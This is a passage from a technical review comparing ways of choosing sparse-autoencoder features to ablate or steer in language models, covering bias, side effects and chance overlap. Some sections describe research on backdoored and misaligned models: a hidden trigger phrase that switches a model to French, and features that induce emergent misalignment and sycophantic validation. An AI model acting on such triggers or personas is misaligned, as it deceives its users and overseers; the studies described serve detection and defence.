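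SAE features do interact, but often only modestly. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt at one layer and removed them in hundreds of random combinations. They fitted a model that adds up the features' separate effects. This additive model left some of the variation in behaviour unexplained in all 57 settings, though often very little. In the 18 main settings, its ranking of new combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Including an effect for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

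Shan and Mueller's ablations cover about 2,100 features in 21 layers, so their effects are probably less additive. Ma, Mei and Sala found that halving the size of the edit made effects more additive in eight of nine settings, which suggests that larger edits cause more interaction.

Interactions can be large when one part of a model takes over from another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help to write "Mary". Ablating them changed the correct name's logit lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Counting answers can't explain this discrepancy, because Gong and colleagues measured logits.

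Something similar could be happening with race. If removing the intersection features makes the model rely more on features in the difference set, and those features encode the stereotype, then removing only the intersection would increase bias, while removing both sets would reduce it. This explanation fits the numbers, but so does the invented example with no interaction. Recording the logits of all four race labels under each ablation would help to decide between the two explanations.

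A single profession with an extreme score may be a simpler explanation for the discrepancy in the education score. It could add as much as 0.97 to the average, which is more than the gap between 2.849 and 2.018.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Shan and Mueller do not report how many features their intersection sets contain, which makes the results hard to compare. An intersection can have at most 100 features per layer and may have far fewer, so its effects could be weak only because the edit is smaller. If only a few features overlap, the difference set is nearly identical to the attribution set and should have nearly the same effects. The Gender–Profession results are consistent with this, since editing the difference set and editing the attribution set gave the same education score and gender scores only 0.001 apart.

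Some overlap will occur even if the rankings are unrelated. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the general rule that two random choices of k features out of d share k²/d on average. With 100 features in each list and N candidates, the expected overlap is

100 × 100/N = 10,000/N

| Candidate features at the layer | Shared by chance | Left in the difference set |
|---|---|---|
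| 16,384 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 400 | 25 | 75 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 |

N should probably be much smaller than the number of features in the SAE. Attribution gives a score of zero to features that are inactive on the prompts, and correlation can't rank features that never fire, so both methods select from the features active at one token position. In three models, Guo and colleagues found only 46 to 409 features that fired at the final token on at least a tenth of their prompts. Rarer features can also be ranked, but a few hundred candidates per layer is plausible.

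The intersection is less reliable when few features are ever active. If only 400 of the layer's features were ever active in the earlier example, the two sets would still share about ten of the 20 relevant features, but they would also share about 19 irrelevant ones (84 × 88/380). Only a third of the intersection would then be relevant, down from 95%. The methods may also make related mistakes, such as both favouring features that respond to the prompt's format, which would lower the share further.

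Tiwari and colleagues compared features aligned with a truth probe and features with large gradients in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the model that Shan and Mueller used. The top 100 of each list had 12 features in common, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. The chance figure is based on all 16,384 features, which makes sense because neither ranking depends on whether a feature is active. The same calculation would exaggerate how meaningful an overlap of 12 was in Shan and Mueller's experiment, because with 800 active candidates, chance alone would produce 12.5.

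### The cutoff of 100

To justify taking 100 features per layer, Shan and Mueller plotted the share of each layer's total attribution that comes from its top k features. In most layers, the curve rises steeply over the first few dozen features and has largely flattened by k = 100, where it reaches 75 to 85%. In the earliest layer, however, the top 100 features account for only about 30%.

This is a reasonable argument for the size of the attribution set, but it doesn't justify the intersection or the difference, which also depend on the correlation ranking. A feature that ranks 30th by attribution and 100th by correlation is in the intersection. If it ranked 101st by correlation, it would be in the difference set instead, although its role in the model would be the same.

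Chance can easily cause such a drop. The profession tasks provide only about 41 independent examples, so a feature with no real association would have a correlation of at least 0.16, positive or negative, about a third of the time. The correlations of features near the cutoff may differ by much less than 0.16.

A fixed number of features also covers a different share of the total absolute attribution in different layers. To reach 80%, Shan and Mueller's attribution set would need about 100 features in most layers and many more in the earliest one. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) instead reports how many features it takes to reach 50%, 80% and 90% of that total. It also reports how many features are active at the relevant positions before any ranking, which is the N needed to calculate chance overlap.

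The cutoff can considerably change the estimate of how much the shared features matter. As Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the features their two lists shared, the proportion of true-or-false answers that flipped rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so ablating them cancelled much of the effect.

### Controls for the choice of features

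A fair test of the intersection would compare it with other sets of the same size. One could ablate random subsets of the attribution set that have as many features in each layer as the intersection. If the intersection is more precise, ablating it should reduce bias more than ablating these subsets does, or damage name recognition less for the same reduction. The matching control for the difference set is to drop random features from the attribution set, as many as the difference set leaves out, and ablate the rest. This would show whether it matters that the features left out of the difference set correlate with the demographic.

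Other studies include random controls. For each set of features they ablated, Hoang and colleagues drew 20 random sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. In one task, ablating five selected features lowered accuracy to 95.7%, while ablating the random sets left it at 98.3% on average. *GKnow* (2026), which examines how gender bias and factual knowledge of gender overlap, reports that ablating random neurons had no statistically significant effect.

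The intersection did well in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, which comes closest to a fair test of it. They ablated 16 features at a time, counted how often the model's answer flipped, and averaged the results over five samples of the data.

| Sixteen features chosen by | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe and gradient (shared) | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Gradient | 5.4% |
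| Random choice | 0.8% |

The shared set flipped about twice as many answers as either list did alone, although it removed less than half as much of the activation vector as the 16 features most aligned with the probe. This supports Shan and Mueller's reasoning that agreement between two methods can identify more influential features. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient ranking can include inactive features, and requiring a second kind of evidence may remove some of them. Shan and Mueller's own intersection had less to gain because their attribution scores multiply the gradient by the activation, which already excludes inactive features.

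Ablating features that control a model's answers can also make it less accurate. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the intersection set flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The intersection set selected on Race–Name may be another such case, since ablating it had a large effect in the wrong direction.

Shan and Mueller also did not test the correlation-only features on their own, as they did the shared features and the attribution-only features. The correlation-only features seem to matter. In the paper's tables, ablating the intersection set selected on Race–Profession left name accuracy at 94.6%, while ablating the whole correlation set reduced it to 81.1%. The extra damage must come from the correlation-only features, either alone or in combination with the shared ones.

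Attribution may have missed these features because it estimated their effect on the profession labels, and a feature can matter little for those labels but a great deal for recognising names. The correlation-only features also appear to account for most of correlation's success on education, where ablating the intersection lowered the score from 1.692 to 1.600 and ablating the whole correlation set lowered it to 1.172. Effects on these scores aren't reliably additive, so measuring how much the correlation-only features contribute would require ablating them by themselves.

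## Effect size and side effects in other direct comparisons

Editing a set of features can greatly change the intended behaviour and still be a bad idea if it changes other things too. Shan and Mueller's attribution ablations lowered race bias on one prompt format but also raised perplexity and collapsed the model's answers about education. Guo and colleagues found larger effects for attribution sets than for correlation sets in all four of their models, but they measured only effect size. CorrSteer's features made a model refuse more safe requests as well as more harmful ones. Studies of other behaviours help show whether attribution usually has larger effects than correlation, and whether those effects come with more damage.

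### Comparing good and bad answers from one model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, looked for the features behind two kinds of bad answer. One model, trained on inaccurate health information, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Another sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have (undesirable validation). They chose prompts that each model answered well on some attempts and badly on others. They collected 35 pairs of answers for misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation, each pair containing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

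For a given answer, the attribution of feature i at token t of the prompt is

δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation vector at that token, ā is the average activation vector over a large collection of prompts, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the answer's log-loss, which is minus its log-probability. The score estimates how much the answer's log-probability would fall if mean ablation moved the feature's component to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average it over the tokens of the prompt and then compare the two answers:

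attribution difference = average δ for the bad answer − average δ for the good answer

Finally, they average this difference over all the pairs.

Suppose a feature's component is 3 above its average, and the gradient of the loss along its direction is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. The scores are then 0.6 and −0.3, so the attribution difference is 0.9. Mean ablation should lower the log-probability of the bad answer by about 0.6 and raise that of the good answer by about 0.3.

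Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activation part of the score is the same for both, and only the gradients differ. Correlating prompt activations with the labels "good" and "bad" would give exactly zero for every feature, because each prompt's activations would appear once with each label. A useful correlation would require measuring activations on the answers themselves, where a feature may only be detecting bad behaviour that has already begun.

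The study's rival ranking instead takes the features whose activations differ most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. The method comes from earlier work at OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose on 44 prompts, steered with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

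Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the top 100 features from each ranking and steered with them one at a time, subtracting each feature in the misaligned model and adding it in an aligned one. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both case studies and both directions, more of the attribution features changed the behaviour than features from the other ranking, and their average effect was larger. The charts also show the typical range of effects for random features, a control that Shan and Mueller's experiment lacked.

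The same feature ranked first by attribution difference in both case studies, and it induced each behaviour more strongly than any other tested feature. Adding it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure must mean percentage points, since the unsteered model showed no misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The tokens most similar to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are political arguments.

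These results favour attribution, but the two rankings use different inputs as well as different scores. A comparison of two models reflects everything that training changed, including changes unrelated to the bad behaviour. The attribution score uses only one model, but it also uses examples of good and bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the two-model method to do even worse after broader training, which would change more features. Because of these differences, their experiment doesn't show how attribution would compare with a correlation computed inside a single model.

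The cutoff of 100 also limits the older method to a tenth of the candidates originally tested, though the method can still find strong features among them. The "toxic persona" feature, which controlled misalignment most strongly in the earlier study, ranked tenth by increase in activation.

The choice of test is also a little odd. Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that the gradient alone is best for finding features that could steer a model towards an answer, while attribution is best for finding the features that caused it. But they tested the features only by steering. Ablating them on the original prompts would have tested more directly whether they caused the bad answers. The gradient alone might even have done best in the steering test, since it did slightly better than the product in Gu and colleagues' image experiment when they steered only a few features.

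Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no side effects. In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention no such limit. If the provocative feature is active in ordinary political argument, subtracting it could change how the model writes about politics, and neither case study would detect that.

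### Steering one concept and measuring the others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured side effects directly. They generated sentences from a grammar that fixes four concepts in each: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Because they knew all four, they could steer one concept and check whether the other three stayed the same.

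They trained several types of SAE on about 382,000 of these sentences, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, they took the feature whose activation correlated most closely with it. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Two scores summarise the results:

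selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in other concepts caused by the same feature|

independence = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the target caused by other concepts' features|

Selectivity is therefore scored per feature, and independence per concept. The table shows an invented example with one value for each of three concepts.

| Feature steered | Change in past tense | Change in positive sentiment | Change in science |
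|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Positive sentiment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Science | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The past-tense and positive-sentiment features both have a selectivity of 1, calculated as 4/(1 + 3) and 2/(1 + 1) respectively. But past tense has an independence of 4/(1 + 1) = 2, while positive sentiment has only 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5, because the science feature affects positive sentiment more than the positive-sentiment feature does.

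Neither score has an upper limit of 1, and both depend on how many values the denominator includes. The experiment used seven to nine values, so a feature that moved everything equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14. The next table shows results for three types of SAE. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. In the data used to train these SAEs, science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1.

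| Model | SAE type | Average independence | Average selectivity | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-70M | SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SSAE | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

An average selectivity between 0.25 and 0.84 means the target moved very roughly two to seven times as far as a typical unrelated value. The features controlled their own concepts, but everything else combined usually changed more than the target did.

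Mueller and colleagues had expected better, because the same SAEs, whatever their type, scored high on a correlational measure called disentanglement. The score is close to 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all of them. The main weakness they found was that each concept was typically spread over about ten features. They therefore predicted that steering would change the target concept too little but would not affect other concepts.

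Disentanglement didn't predict selective steering because it depends only on when a feature is active, while the effect of steering depends on what the later layers do with the feature's direction. For example, a feature could fire only on sentences in the past tense, but its direction could also make words typical of news reports more likely. Its disentanglement would be perfect, yet amplifying it would change both tense and domain. Amplifying it to five times its highest normal activation may add to the problem, since the correlational data don't show how the model responds to such values.

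Interactions between features don't explain the side effects either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the separate changes in log-odds predicted the joint change with an R² between 0.98 and 1, so each feature must affect several concepts by itself. Shan and Mueller's bias scores were much less additive, but Mueller and colleagues steered pairs of features in one layer and used a measure that is more likely to add up.

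Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen by attribution (activation times gradient), using the output of a probe on the last layer as the target. These features generally had a much larger effect on the concepts than those chosen by correlation, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. They show these results as heatmaps without scores, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

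Their explanation is that attribution ranks features by the size of their effect on the target, regardless of their effects on anything else. A feature that moves the target by 10 and three other concepts by 5 each ranks above one that moves the target by 4 and nothing else. Correlation doesn't favour features without side effects either, but a feature that closely tracks one concept may happen to be a little more specific to it.

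Attribution was bound to do well on effect size, because the same last-layer probe supplied the target of the gradient and the measure of success. The slight loss of selectivity may come from the size of the edits. If the target's response levels off under strong steering while other concepts keep moving, any feature with a large effect would look less selective than it would at a lower strength. To separate the choice of feature from the size of the edit, one could adjust the strength until both features moved the target equally, then compare their effects on the other concepts.

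### Predicting which features have clean effects

If attribution ignores side effects, one remedy is to combine it with a second score that estimates them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether such a score is possible, using 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the residual stream in a range of contexts and measured two properties:

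stability = average cosine similarity between the change in the logits in each context and the average change

collateral per effect = number of later features that move by more than 0.05 / size of the change in the logits

A feature that moves 12 later features and changes the logits by 4 has a collateral score of 3. Duan then trained a regression to predict both properties from statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how closely other features' directions cluster around the feature's own and which features tend to be active with it.

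The predictions helped, but in different ways across models. Duan compared new features that the regression rated as clean with those it rated as messy. In GPT-2, the features rated clean were more stable and had lower collateral. The benefit was clear only for stability in Pythia-70M and only for collateral in Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma-2-2B showed a partial benefit for collateral. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a screening rule from one model may not work in another.

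The collateral score can mislead as a guide to ablation because its denominator is the total change in the logits, wanted or unwanted. A feature that disturbs thousands of irrelevant tokens can therefore appear to have few side effects. Selectivity, as Mueller and colleagues define it, avoids this by putting only the intended change in the numerator. Stability has a different problem, because it would penalise the copying features in Hoang and colleagues' study, whose effects vary with the context. Duan also added only one unit of each direction, a much smaller edit than most in the other studies.

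### GradSAE and questions about a passage

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) compares two ways of ranking features, using both ablation and steering. Its method, GradSAE, ranks features by activation times gradient, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and keeps only those with a positive score, meaning those that support the model's answer. The other method ranks features by average activation alone.

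The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, with an SAE of about 131,000 features at layer 9, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages where the answer is a phrase from the passage. It included only questions the model answered correctly, set the top-ranked features to zero at every token, and measured how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

| Features set to zero | Right answers, ranked by activation | Right answers, ranked by activation × gradient |
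|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Zeroing a single feature chosen by GradSAE made the model lose almost a fifth of its answers, nearly four times as many as zeroing the most active feature. Zeroing the features ranked lowest by either method left at least 98% of the answers intact, so passing the activations through an SAE doesn't by itself explain the losses.

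GradSAE's advantage was larger at later layers. When the number of features zeroed was about half the number active on a token, 69.5% of answers at layer 31 stayed correct under the activation ranking and 6.5% under GradSAE. GradSAE also had an advantage in Llama 3 8B, where zeroing one feature left 88.6% of answers correct under the activation ranking and 65.7% under GradSAE.

In the steering test, Shu and colleagues tried to make the model answer a question other than the one in the prompt. They removed the top features for the current question and inserted the top features, with their activations, from another question about the same passage. With ten features, the model gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases with GradSAE's ranking and 4.6% with the activation ranking. With about 51 features, the rates fell to 3.4% and 0.2%, a drop they attribute to less coherent output.

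The experiment compares attribution with average activation, a weaker baseline than correlation. Average activation involves no label, so it favours features that are strongly active on any passage of this kind. The top sets for different questions about the same passage shared 89.9% of their features under the activation ranking and 50.5% under GradSAE, so the activation ranking mostly reflected the passage. A ranking by correlation with some property of the answer might have excluded those shared features.

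The top halves of the two rankings shared 18.06% of their features. As with the intersection sets in the bias experiment, this figure is hard to interpret without the number of candidates. About 103 features are active on a typical token, and if those were the only candidates, two random halves would share 50%. If 1,000 different features were active somewhere in the passage, two random sets of the same size would share about 5%.

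Shu and colleagues also did not measure side effects separately. A model that has lost only the fact a question asks about gets the same zero as a model that can no longer answer anything. At layer 20, GradSAE's ablation cut exact answers to 9.1%, but the answers still had an average word-overlap score of 38.4%, so many contained some of the right words, and part of the damage may have been to their form. Each passage in the dataset comes with about five questions, so one could easily test selectivity by ablating the features selected for one question and checking whether the model still answers the others.

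### Activation and gradient on their own

GradSAE's results show that activation alone poorly predicts a feature's influence. Tiwari and colleagues also had little success with the gradient alone in their experiment on true-or-false answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried a method that uses no gradient of the model's output. A feature's contribution to a probe's score is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the probe's. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, so that the weighted contributions reproduced the probe's score with as little total weight as possible. Ablating the 16 features with the largest weights flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the 16 chosen only for their alignment with the probe. Removing the probe's entire direction from the residual stream flipped only slightly more, 18.1%.

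A probe combined with activations did very well, which is evidence against the view that only gradients can find influential features. It probably did well because this probe's direction already strongly influenced the answer. The detectors of invented entities in Galeone and colleagues' experiment had no such influence, so combining them with activations would probably not have helped. Tiwari and colleagues did not test activation times gradient, so their experiment can't be used to rank it against the learned weights.

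After ablation, every output was still a valid "True" or "False". Ablating the 16 features that ranked highly on both the probe and the gradient changed the model's next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.11, measured with natural logarithms. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe flipped half as many answers and gave a divergence of 0.05. The divergence includes the intended change in the probabilities of "True" and "False", so it can't show how much of the difference was a side effect.

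An experiment with hidden triggers shows that features chosen as detectors can have large effects, but that this depends on the SAE. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied an English and French model whose developers had trained it to switch to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. Two types of SAE contained features that detected the trigger perfectly. Ablating the selected features lowered the rate of switching by up to 0.79 with JumpReLU SAEs, but by no more than 0.06 with the other type, which learns nested sets of features.

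### A toy model with known features

In a language model, nobody knows the true features, so a failed ablation could mean that the SAE found the wrong ones. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this ambiguity by using a tiny network that compresses 32 inputs into eight numbers and then reconstructs them. The network learned to represent 22 of the inputs, each with its own known direction. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers and matched each true direction to the SAE feature whose direction was most similar. A match counted as successful if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

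Bal then presented one input at a time, set its matched feature to zero and calculated

specificity = drop in that input's reconstruction / average absolute change in the other outputs

In the first run, 17 of the 22 best matches in a deliberately poor SAE were causally inert, because the matched feature was never active when its input was present. The paper's abstract describes these as up to 77% of the features that passed the standard bar, but only one of the 17 had passed it. In a second, fairer run with stricter control of randomness, 3 of the 18 features that passed the bar in the poor SAE were inert, as were 2 of 22 in a good SAE. Some of these inert features were nearly perfect matches, with cosine similarities up to 0.9998.

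The inert features in the good SAE have a simple explanation. The network had saved space by giving some pairs of inputs opposite directions, d and −d. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair, with an activation of roughly

z = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Ablation works when only the first input is present, because the feature is active. When only the second is present, x₁ − x₂ is negative and the activation is zero, so ablation changes nothing. The match looks perfect anyway because the comparison ignores the sign. Steering still works because subtracting the feature's direction raises the second input's reconstruction. Its specificities are 203 and 310 for the two matches where ablation has no effect.

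This failure mainly affects researchers who pick features by their similarity to a probe or to a token's direction. Gradient attribution excludes inactive features, and activation correlation would rank the feature low for the second input because the feature's activity follows the first.

The audit also suggests that SAEs do not inevitably cause the side effects seen in language models. Ablations in the good SAE had a median specificity of 134, meaning that the target typically moved more than a hundred times as far as the average of the other outputs. Bal then applied a similar test to GPT-2, using prompts about 83 subjects such as beekeeping and cartography. Only seven features passed even a looser threshold of 0.5, one of those was inert, and the median specificity was 1.63. Seven features are too few for a reliable estimate, and the prompts only approximate the true concepts, but the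 contrast fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that features with tidy activations can still have side effects once many later layers have acted on them.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Intervention | Selectors compared | Effect on the target | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Steering one feature at a time | Attribution difference in one model; activation difference between two models | Larger on average for attribution | Not reported |
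| Mueller and colleagues | Steering one feature at a time | Activation × gradient; correlation with a concept | Much larger for activation × gradient | Slightly less selective for activation × gradient |
| Shu and colleagues | Zero ablation of ten features | Activation × gradient; average activation | Right answers fell to 51.2%; to 91.8% | Not measured separately |
| Shu and colleagues | Replacing ten features with another question's | Activation × gradient; average activation | Other answer given in 8.0%; in 4.6% | Not measured separately |
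| Tiwari and colleagues | Zero ablation of 16 features | Gradient alone; probe alignment; learned weights using activation and alignment | 5.4%, 6.1% and 17.6% of answers flipped | All answers stayed valid |
| Bal | Zero ablation of one feature at a time | Similarity of direction only, in a good and a poor SAE | None for 2 of 22 matches; none for 3 of 18 | Target moved 134 and 68 times as far as the average other output (medians) |
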